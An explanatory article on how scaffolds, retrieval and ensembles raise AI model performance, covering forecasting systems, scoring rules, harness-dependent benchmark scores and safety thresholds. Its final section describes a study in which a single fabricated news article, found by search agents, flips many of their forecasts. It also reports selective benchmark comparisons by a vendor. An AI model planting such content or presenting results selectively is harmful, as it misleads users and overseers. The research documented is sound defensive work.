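# Scaffolding, retrieval and ensembling: how systems built on general AI models gain an edge in one domain, and how long it lasts

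## Models, the systems built on them, and the order in which abilities arrive

A general AI model is a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text in reply. It is called general because the same model can translate a letter, write computer code, summarise a contract or estimate the probability of an election result. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Scaffolding, retrieval and ensembling are ways to improve a model's results on a particular task without retraining it. An engineer gives the model documents, connects it to tools such as a search engine, has it make several attempts, and writes an ordinary program to organise the work.

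Engineers like this approach because changing a system's design is often much faster than waiting for the next training run, and for many applications it also brings more improvement for the money (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*). It also interests people who worry that AI will bring abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and who hope that AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and monitoring treaties can arrive first. That order is hard to arrange with general models, because a new model tends to be better at everything at once. It might be easier to arrange with systems built for one purpose, depending on how much they add to the models inside them and for how long.

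### Models, calls and cutoffs

Developers train a language model by running an enormous body of text through a statistical model and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Further rounds of training turn this predictor into a model that follows instructions. Training then stops, and the numbers stay fixed until the company releases a new version. To use the model, a person or a program sends it a text, called the prompt, and gets a text back. Each such exchange is a call, and it changes nothing inside the model. Chat products seem to remember what a user wrote earlier only because the program around the model resends the conversation with every new message.

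The model's information is also fixed, and the date at which its training text ends is called the training cutoff. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 31 May 2024 for o3, which it released in 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, calls a single date a simplification, though a good rule of thumb. In one of the report's examples, Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that his company's Grok 4 model would come out just after 4 July. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price therefore works as a probability, the odds of a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. The market resolved to yes on 22 July. Without outside help, o3 could only have guessed, because Musk made the announcement more than a year after its training text ended.

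People compare models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. It depends a good deal on how the test is run. Zaharia and colleagues list two scores for Google's Gemini on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Gemini got 83.7% when the prompt held five sample questions with their answers, and 90.04% when Google had it answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer whenever enough of the 32 agreed.

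Testing a forecasting system on past events is quick because the outcomes are already known, but a model whose training text runs past an event may contain the answer. Alur and colleagues give the example of a 2023 benchmark that asks who would win the 2024 US presidential election. The question is a fair test of models from 2023, but a model from 2025 could answer it from memory. To avoid this problem, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested only on questions that opened on or after 1 June 2023, later than the training cutoff of every model they used, and discarded questions that straddled that date. They also limited the system's search to articles published before a simulated forecast date, so that it could not see later news. A test on past events that hides later information from the system is called a backtest.

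### A forecasting system, step by step

Suppose that in late June 2025 someone wants a probability for the Grok 4 question. A single call to o3 gives a probability based on outdated information. A small program can do better. It has the model write search queries, sends them to a news search engine, and gives the model the resulting articles along with the question. The model works through the evidence and ends with a probability. The program runs this process ten times. The ten probabilities differ, partly because each run searches for different things and partly because a language model's output has some randomness. The program then combines them into one.

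A scaffold, or harness, is the program that sets a model's prompts, its tools, the number of calls and the order of steps. Retrieval means finding documents or data outside the model and adding them to its input. An ensemble is a set of answers to the same question that a program combines into one. The model and everything built around it form a system, which Zaharia and colleagues call a compound AI system. The model on its own is the base model.

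Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is close to this sketch. It makes ten forecasts per question, and in each run the model chooses its next search based on the results of the last one. A supervisor stage then looks for points on which the ten forecasts disagree and runs searches on those. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving something like 60% to events that should get 85%, so the last step uses simple arithmetic to push the combined forecast away from 50%.

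### Scoring a forecast

An 80% forecast is neither simply right nor simply wrong, so forecasting needs a scoring rule that works on probabilities, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25.

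The rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of his day tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they expected, because working out what would please the scoring system was often easier than working out the weather. His own rule takes the temptation away, and a little algebra shows how. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces f, the score to expect is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, and it vanishes when f equals p. With a true chance of 80%, an honest forecast can expect 0.16, while announcing 100% or 60% can expect 0.20 either way. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

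A Brier score is meaningful only when compared with another score on the same questions, because the first term, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the events were to begin with, which no forecaster can change. In Brier's own example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time, with no ability to tell one occasion from another, would get 0.21 on the modern scale, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The same strategy scores better still when events are rarer. AIA Forecaster scored 0.0753 on 76 prediction-market questions from ForecastBench, an academic benchmark, and 0.1258 on 1,610 questions that Alur and colleagues collected from busier markets. The market prices also did worse on the second set, 0.1106 against 0.0965, so much of the decline in accuracy comes from harder questions.

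With that proviso, the score can measure what a system adds. On the 914 test questions of Halawi and colleagues, the best base model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, scored 0.208. Their system, which searched the news, produced several forecasts and averaged them, scored 0.179. The crowd of human forecasters scored 0.149. The system gain, the difference between the system and its base model, was 0.029, about half the distance to the crowd. Not all of this gain came from the scaffold, because Halawi and colleagues had also trained one of their models further on forecasts that had beaten the crowd.

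Alur and colleagues measured a much larger effect on questions whose outcomes were not yet known. In August 2025 they ran AIA Forecaster on open prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The second score is worse than answering 50% to everything, so without search it must have been confidently wrong fairly often. But 64 questions is a small sample, and markets that close within days of the test probably depend on fresh news more than most questions do. On 498 ForecastBench questions it scored 0.1140 with search and 0.1230 without, a real but much smaller gap.

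Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, uses a different measure, the peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it using the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The peer score is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others', times 100. If two people forecast an event at 80% and 50% and it happens, their log scores are −0.22 and −0.69, and their peer scores are +47 and −47. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

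A peer score depends on the field, so the same forecasts earn more against weak opponents than against strong ones, and a score from one tournament does not carry over to another. The logarithm also penalizes overconfidence severely. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. The Brier score penalizes those two wrong forecasts almost equally, at 0.98 and 0.998. A system that is occasionally very sure of something false can therefore do respectably on the Brier score and poorly on the log score.

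### Choosing the order

Interest in such systems among people who study catastrophic risk goes back to an older idea, unrelated to language models, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that bans would work. He argued that if a technology is feasible and very profitable, somebody will probably build it, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, defences against microscopic weapons should be in place before many powers can build the weapons, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should be developed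 ahead of biological warfare agents.

Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless responsible countries make it. He also wanted to promote information technology, surveillance and the enhancement of human intelligence, because he thought they help against many threats. He still held this view while granting in a footnote that greater intelligence also makes wicked people better at doing harm and that dictators can use surveillance.

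Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies in a working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022). Their model case is climate change, where governments have deliberately favoured low-emission technologies over high-emission ones. They sorted the technologies worth favouring into defensive ones, ones that make a risky technology safer, and substitutes that do the same job at less risk. Applying the principle requires foreseeing which technologies will raise or lower a risk and being able to change their relative timing. They concluded that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. In an accompanying note, they credited the concept to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier academic article had tried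 to set out the principle comprehensively. A peer-reviewed article by Sandbrink et al. (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, made a similar proposal under the new name.

More recently, Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, applied the idea to AI tools. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up particular uses of AI, including forecasting, automated negotiation and treaty verification. Forethought argues that when AI is moving fast, gaining even a few weeks or months could be enough for a risk-reducing ability to arrive before the ability that creates the risk. Speeding up a good tool is also politically easier than holding back a bad one, because a single group can often do it without anyone else's agreement.

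Bostrom's examples were separate technologies. A laboratory that improves a vaccine does not usually produce a weapon as a by-product. But general models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a company that trains a model with better judgement about elections has probably also trained one that is better at programming, including for people who want to break into computers. Developers therefore have little control over the order in which abilities arrive in the models themselves.

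News search and ten combined forecasts, on the other hand, improve a model's forecasting but not its chemistry. Forethought lists scaffolding as one way to get a useful tool sooner, and accepts that the next generation of models may make a given scaffold obsolete. On this view, the effort could still be worth it if the boost comes during a critical period or helps to produce something that lasts, such as better data. How much time a scaffold gains, and who else can use the same scaffold for something harmful, are both empirical questions.

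## When a score belongs to a system and not to a model

Measuring what a scaffold adds requires knowing where the model ends and the scaffold begins. In March 2024 that looked fairly easy. Zaharia and colleagues, on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task using "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". A model was just the next-token predictor.

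Speed and cost were only part of their case for building systems. In an invented example, the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems and tripling its training budget raises that to 35%, while a system that samples many attempts from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. Training cannot supply some features at all. Every user of a model gets the same weights (the internal numbers that training sets), so if a company wants its assistant to answer each employee using only the files that employee may open, it has to check permissions in ordinary code. Code outside the model can also filter its output or attach citations. A model also has a single price and level of quality, but many people would gladly pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion instead of a few cents for GPT-4's first try.

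Many of their examples were pipelines that engineers had designed by hand for one kind of task. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem and filtered them. Practice has since changed, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning competition, treats the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of 2025. In this loop, a program has a model attempt a task, returns some signal of how the attempt went, and repeats. By 2026 such programs were usually called harnesses, and companies that train models were selling them too. The technology site TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* names Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the sellers. A product named after a model may therefore already contain much of what people in 2024 would have called a system.

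### Five kinds of improvement after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the techniques that improve a model after its main training run into five kinds. It measures each gain by the extra training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) needed for the same improvement. Only some of the techniques change the model's weights.

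| Kind | Example | Are the weights different afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Yes, through extra training that took about 0.1% of the original compute |
| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning | No |
| Scaffolding | An agent program that hands sub-tasks to copies of the model and keeps a memory | No |
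| Solution selection | Taking the most common of many answers, or having a "verifier" model rate 100 candidates | Not for voting; a verifier needs training of its own |
| Data generation | Training the model further on carefully cleaned scientific text | Yes, always |

The kinds overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers. The entry for tool use is dated, because in 2023 researchers had to train a model to use a browser. Current models are already trained to use tools, so an engineer can usually connect a new tool by changing only code.

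A technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged can still be expensive to run. The agent scaffold that Davidson and colleagues examined cost about 80 times as much to run on a programming benchmark as the model alone, and using a verifier to choose among 100 candidates cost 200 times as much. A score therefore describes a model, a scaffold and a budget together, and nobody can reproduce it without knowing all three.

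### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, published by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed, and 100% means that it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on games it keeps off the internet, using two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, were these:

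| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

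The weights were the same in both harnesses, but the amount of information the model could carry from one action to the next differed. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to keep. With the Provider Adapter, its private reasoning also persists between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and a summary replaces the older part of the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). On the games both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Even its no-reasoning setting beat the best Standard run by 34 points, which suggests that much of the gap comes from keeping a fuller record of the game.

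The budget varied along with the harness. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs exceeded that. The policy also bases each result on a single run, so the strange dip at "low" may be partly noise.

OpenAI had argued for the two settings some weeks before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on puzzle games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. On this account, the plain harness had removed earlier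 reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to use.

ARC Prize kept its harness plain to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build a system for the task, The Decoder reported in March 2026. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. After OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer of a model's API (the interface through which programs call it), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that different settings for different companies create a parity problem, but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

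In September ARC Prize accordingly treated the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It called Astra a step change and said it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, a result from the Provider Adapter. It declined to call Astra AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

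OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, draws the simpler conclusion that the benchmark is saturated. It compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses Astra's two settings but does not mention that the other models ran without them.

TNW objected that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admitted that its own coverage had first printed the mismatched pair. After *Fortune* found that OpenAI had changed five published metrics since the launch, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained more broadly about companies that rerun evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a release, and proposed that companies explain them.

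The objection to the mismatched pair is right, but the 99.9% score is genuine. Any API customer can use the same settings, and OpenAI uses them in its own products, so the higher figure probably better reflects the performance users get. Sol also scores higher with these settings, but its 38.3% came from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the unpublished ones. The gap between the two models with these settings could therefore be somewhat smaller than 62 points, though Astra is far ahead on either harness.

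Differences in harness distort comparisons between companies even more. Strands Agents, a maker of open-source agent software, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the 25 public games with a harness that let it search a log of past moves and write its own programs. This is the vendor's own claim, and anyone can study the public games in advance. If it holds, two models that were 32 points apart on the Standard harness score about the same once each has a good enough harness. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to the Brazilian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026). With so many systems near the maximum, readers can learn very little about a model from its score on this benchmark unless the harness and cost are reported too.

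### Where the line blurs

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues listed step-by-step reasoning as a prompting technique that multiplied running costs by ten. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without such prompting, with a setting that controls how long. Such a model still counts as a model under the 2024 definition, because it answers a single call without using any other component. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* nevertheless separates "reasoning systems" from base models that answer in one shot. Reasoning mainly changes the budget. Astra's scores on the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the same model and scaffold.

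Context management on the vendor's servers is harder to classify. A customer who turns on compaction calls a single named model, but code the customer cannot inspect controls what stays in the model's context. By the 2024 definition this is a system. Chollet's test depends on whether the vendor built the code for the benchmark and whether everyone can use it, regardless of where it runs. That rule is sensible for a competition, but the system being tested can still change without a new model. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental way for its coding product, Codex, to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. It planned to make this the default within weeks, which would give users a different system with the same model.

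A router sends each input to whichever of several models seems best suited to it, so its score belongs to no single model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a related rule to reach 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system played every game with Claude Opus 4.8, replayed any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. Someone using the system on a real problem couldn't apply this rule, because they wouldn't know the score.

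Evaluators disagree even about simple handovers, in which a second model answers because the first one's safeguards blocked the request. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on medical questions, it let Opus 5 answer those that Fable's provider refused and counted the results as Fable's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that another leaderboard dropped nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model, so Fable's score covered 113 tasks while GPT-6.2 Astra's covered all 122. Counting the substitute's answers credits one model with another's work, while dropping them may remove the hardest or most sensitive tasks from only one model's score.

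An ensemble can also include a model that somebody has trained further, as Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system did. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR and unrelated to ARC Prize, built a GPT-4 agent that generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a "reward model" rated highest. The reward model was a version of GPT-4 trained further on 8,947 human ratings. The model that generated the actions was left as OpenAI had trained it, so whether such a system improved "without retraining" depends on which component one means. To find out how much the further-trained model contributed, an evaluator has to run the system without it.

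### Thresholds for models, thresholds for systems

Whether a score belongs to a system or a model matters because companies and governments attach safety duties to scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds of dangerous ability, and OpenAI reports its findings by model. It judged that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the same finding for the two later models.

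There are good reasons to start from the model. One company controls the weights before release, but anyone with access can build a scaffold. Systems can hide ability as well as add it. OpenAI's testers found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could turn unknown flaws into attacks on hardened browsers. The version on sale refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. A threshold based on the product's behaviour would have missed the danger, which returns if someone steals the weights.

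A model-based threshold needs some allowance for scaffolds that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered hazardous. ARC Evals recommended a safety margin for the same reason, to cover the developer's own later improvements as well as malicious outsiders. The right size for the margin is hard to determine. In ARC Evals' tests, better prompts, tools and the reward model together raised success by only 8 points, which was not statistically significant, while changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 changed Astra's score by 37 points. No fixed margin suits both results, so evaluators would do better to test with the strongest scaffold they can find, publish its details and cost, and retest the same weights when scaffolds improve.

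Companies' 2025 frameworks partly addressed this. OpenAI's, revised that April, covered agent systems as well as models and called for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time. It also required another look if a major change in deployment, such as letting customers train the model further, made the old assessment unreliable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, called for a new assessment once six months' worth of further training and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. It used time because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect.

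The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates finished systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, but it regulates general ability at the level of the model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations, and it gives the provider of such a model extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including the tools it has access to. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder stays below that threshold however much the scaffold raises the score.

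## Retrieval of evidence the model was not trained on

The most basic thing a scaffold can add is information from after the model's training cutoff. Retrieval supplies it, but the answer then depends on the search results, which may be irrelevant, written after the event, or false.

### From question to passages

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a typical question: as of 1 July 2026, will the first official estimate of UK growth in the second quarter exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter? A retrieval system begins by having a model turn the question into search queries. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), the model writes up to four: one for the rule and source that will settle the question (here, the statistics office and its release), one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and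 one for reasons the likely outcome might not occur.

Search engines match queries to texts in two main ways. Keyword search ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it is good at finding names. Embedding search uses a second model to convert every text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "the economy shrank" to a query about falling GDP, though they share no important words.

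Many companies combine the two kinds of search. The system built for the experiments in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cuts articles into 220-word passages and takes the 50 best matches from each kind. It merges the two lists by giving a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A passage that ranks tenth on both lists gets 0.029 points and beats one that ranks first on a single list, which gets 0.016. A slower model, called a reranker, then compares each of the top 20 passages with the query and keeps the best five. In a backtest, a date filter also removes articles published after the date being simulated. The system puts the question and the remaining passages, with their dates and sources, into the prompt, and the model answers.

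### Fixed pipelines and agentic search

In 2024 these steps usually ran once, in a fixed order. In Halawi and colleagues' forecaster, for example, the model saw the search results only after it had written all its queries. If an article mentioned that a statistics office had postponed a data release, the model could not search for more about the delay.

In agentic search, the model reads each result and then decides whether to search again or answer. The agents in *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on prediction markets, repeat this until they commit to a forecast. Agentic search costs much more than searching once. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.26 per forecast with their rebuilt version of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents each run up to six searches, compared with $0.003 for a single-search system.

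Alur and colleagues compared the two approaches on 498 ForecastBench questions, using two commercial search services that they call A and B. To isolate the effect of search, they left out the stages that reconcile and adjust the forecasts.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed pipeline | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, fixed pipeline | 0.1174 |
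| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by about 0.0034 over fixed search with either service. Switching from service B to service A improved it slightly more, by about 0.0043, whether the search was fixed or agentic. Alur and colleagues suspect that B's web pages contained too little relevant text, while A returned direct answers to narrow questions. The differences are small but consistent, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

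### Why search seemed useless in 2024

The first two rows are nearly the same, which helps explain why two 2024 papers found no benefit from search. The paper that introduced ForecastBench reported that its best language-model forecaster did no searching, and that adding search made forecasts worse. The other paper, on ensembles of models, found no evidence that internet search helped. Alur and colleagues attribute these results partly to simple, fixed pipelines like the one in the second row.

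Their other explanation is that researchers often put the market price in the prompt. Traders have already read the news, so the price reflects much of what a search would find. Alur and colleagues tested this on the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. Without search or price, the model scored 0.116. Adding the price improved the score to 0.103, adding search instead improved it to 0.085, and adding both improved it to 0.075. The price therefore gave about 42% of the improvement that search gave. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model that saw only the price would have scored better by repeating it.

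But in the same comparison, search improved the score by 0.028 with the market price in the prompt and by 0.031 without it, so the price hides little of the value of a good search. Weak search was probably the larger problem in 2024, although 76 questions are too few to be sure. AIA Forecaster's score of 0.075 on these questions also includes help from the market.

In most later tests, search also helped. Wang and colleagues gave eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, and all eight did better with retrieval. Their rescaled Brier score gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts. The best model scored 55 without tools (a Brier score of about 0.20), and the leading group scored 57 to 58 with them (about 0.18). A model's gain closely tracked the number of pages it read and had little to do with how well it forecast without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most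 accurate without tools, read less than one page per question, and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most.

An agent's freedom to search therefore helps little if the model rarely uses it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that greater agency does not by itself demonstrate higher accuracy. The benefit of searching also depends on what the search can reach. In *Hindcast* (2026), which gives models a frozen archive of the discussion site Reddit, retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. It helped most on questions that the archive covered well and hardly changed accuracy on those it did not cover.

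Tao and colleagues separated the effect of the search from the effect of the model more cleanly. Every two days they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open market questions, and later had different models forecast from the same recordings. Changing the service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. In the cases where models trailed the market most, public information that the model never received accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information that it misread. The 0.043 is a rough figure because it comes from one batch of 144 scored questions. Even so, engineers who want a better forecaster may do well to improve the search before paying for a stronger model.

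### Search results from the future

Most of these comparisons are backtests, in which a model with search can find the outcome because it is already on today's web. A model without tools does not have this problem.

Search engines can restrict results to a period, but they rely on the date attached to each page, and the page may have changed since then. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the shares of Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live price display on a page. A query about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same cutoff, returned the current Wikipedia article, which mentioned a rating milestone he reached in December 2024. Sidebars and related headlines can also leak later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*,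 add that the ranking of results may reflect later events, because a page that became important afterwards can rise to the top.

Two audits suggest that date filters alone do almost nothing to keep out information from after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. Forecasts based on clean pages scored 0.24 and those based on the leakiest pages scored 0.10 (lower is better), so leakage can produce a larger apparent gain than any real improvement in this section. When Tao and colleagues reran their own queries with date filters on after the markets had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

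Alur and colleagues estimate that leaks affected about 1.65% of AIA Forecaster's search results. They excluded pages that often leaked and used a language model to check 4,411 search results, and the model flagged 236. They then read 502 results by hand and found real leaks in 16 of the 81 that the model had flagged and 9 of the 421 that it had passed. From this they inferred that about 47 of the flagged results were real leaks and that the model had missed another 26, for a total of 73.

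That estimate is probably too low. The hand-read sample contained three times the usual share of flagged results, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. If 9 in 421 unflagged results leak, the judge missed nearly 90 leaks, and about 3% of all results leak. Each forecast also draws on many results, so the share of questions with at least one leak must be higher than either figure.

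Alur and colleagues' other checks are more reassuring. Removing every flagged response changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags brought it to 0.1166. Neither check can catch leaks that the judge missed. The test on open markets avoids this problem because nobody had written about the outcomes yet. Besides the 64 markets that closed within days, it covered 1,750 that were still open. For these, the squared distance between the system's forecasts and the market prices was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without. Agreement with market prices is weaker evidence than correct forecasts, but leakage cannot explain why search brought the forecasts closer to the prices.

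The amount of leakage also depends on the model that writes the queries. When Alur and colleagues put OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b into the system, it scored 0.1076 on their harder benchmark, better than the market's 0.1106 (lower is better). They then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and dismissed the score as illusory.

Researchers now use several safeguards to keep retrieved pages from revealing the outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, screens them with a model, limits the dates that other tools can reach, and blocks sites that announce outcomes. Wang and colleagues built an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. They added live web pages only after a check by a model that sees neither the question nor the answer,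 which withheld 16% of the pages. Tao and colleagues save the search results while the questions are still open, which avoids the problem but requires planning ahead and waiting. A model can also leak the outcome from its own training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) detects this by breaking the model's reasoning into individual claims and checking when each one became known.

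### One fabricated article

A search with a perfect date filter can still return false information. Zhang and Stadie (Stadie also worked on AIA Forecaster) studied the weakest attacker they could define, one who knows the forecasting question, has no access to the system, and publishes one false news story. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, a language model wrote an article about an invented event that favoured one side, without stating the outcome or giving the forecaster instructions.

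The researchers tested eight systems. Five searched once and forecast once, and a sixth repeated this eight times and took the median forecast. The other two were rebuilt versions of systems near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard, AIA Forecaster and a Grok-based system from xAI. All eight searched frozen archives of real news, to which the researchers had added the fake news.

First they placed the article directly in the model's context. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% changed sides on the share questions and 74% on the others, in systems that search once. Adding a genuine article in the same position changed the decision about a third as often, so the invented claim did most of the work. Then they let each system search for itself:

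| Questions | Searches once: found it / changed sides | AIA design: found it / changed sides | Grok design: found it / changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The second number in each pair is again the share of opposing forecasts that switched to the attacker's side. Some of these switches are noise. About 20% of the share-price forecasts changed sides even when the system that searched once had not found the article, because many were close to zero to begin with. Only about 5% of the forecasts on the other questions did, so the political results are the clearest.

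The advanced systems do worse on politics because they search well. Ten agents with differently worded queries find an article that a single query misses. Once found, the article affects AIA Forecaster less than it affects a simple system, mainly because each agent reads about 22 passages instead of five. On politics, this smaller effect fell far short of offsetting the greater chance of finding the article.

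In one run, the Grok design forecast that Disney shares would rise 1.4% over five days, but after it was given a fake report of a $2.5 billion government fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall. The models had no means of checking such a report. When Zhang and Stadie tested them on single passages, they flagged 98% of the fakes as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine news. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor stage of AIA Forecaster noted that the event was thinly sourced. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence is high, so these notes rarely affected the final forecast.

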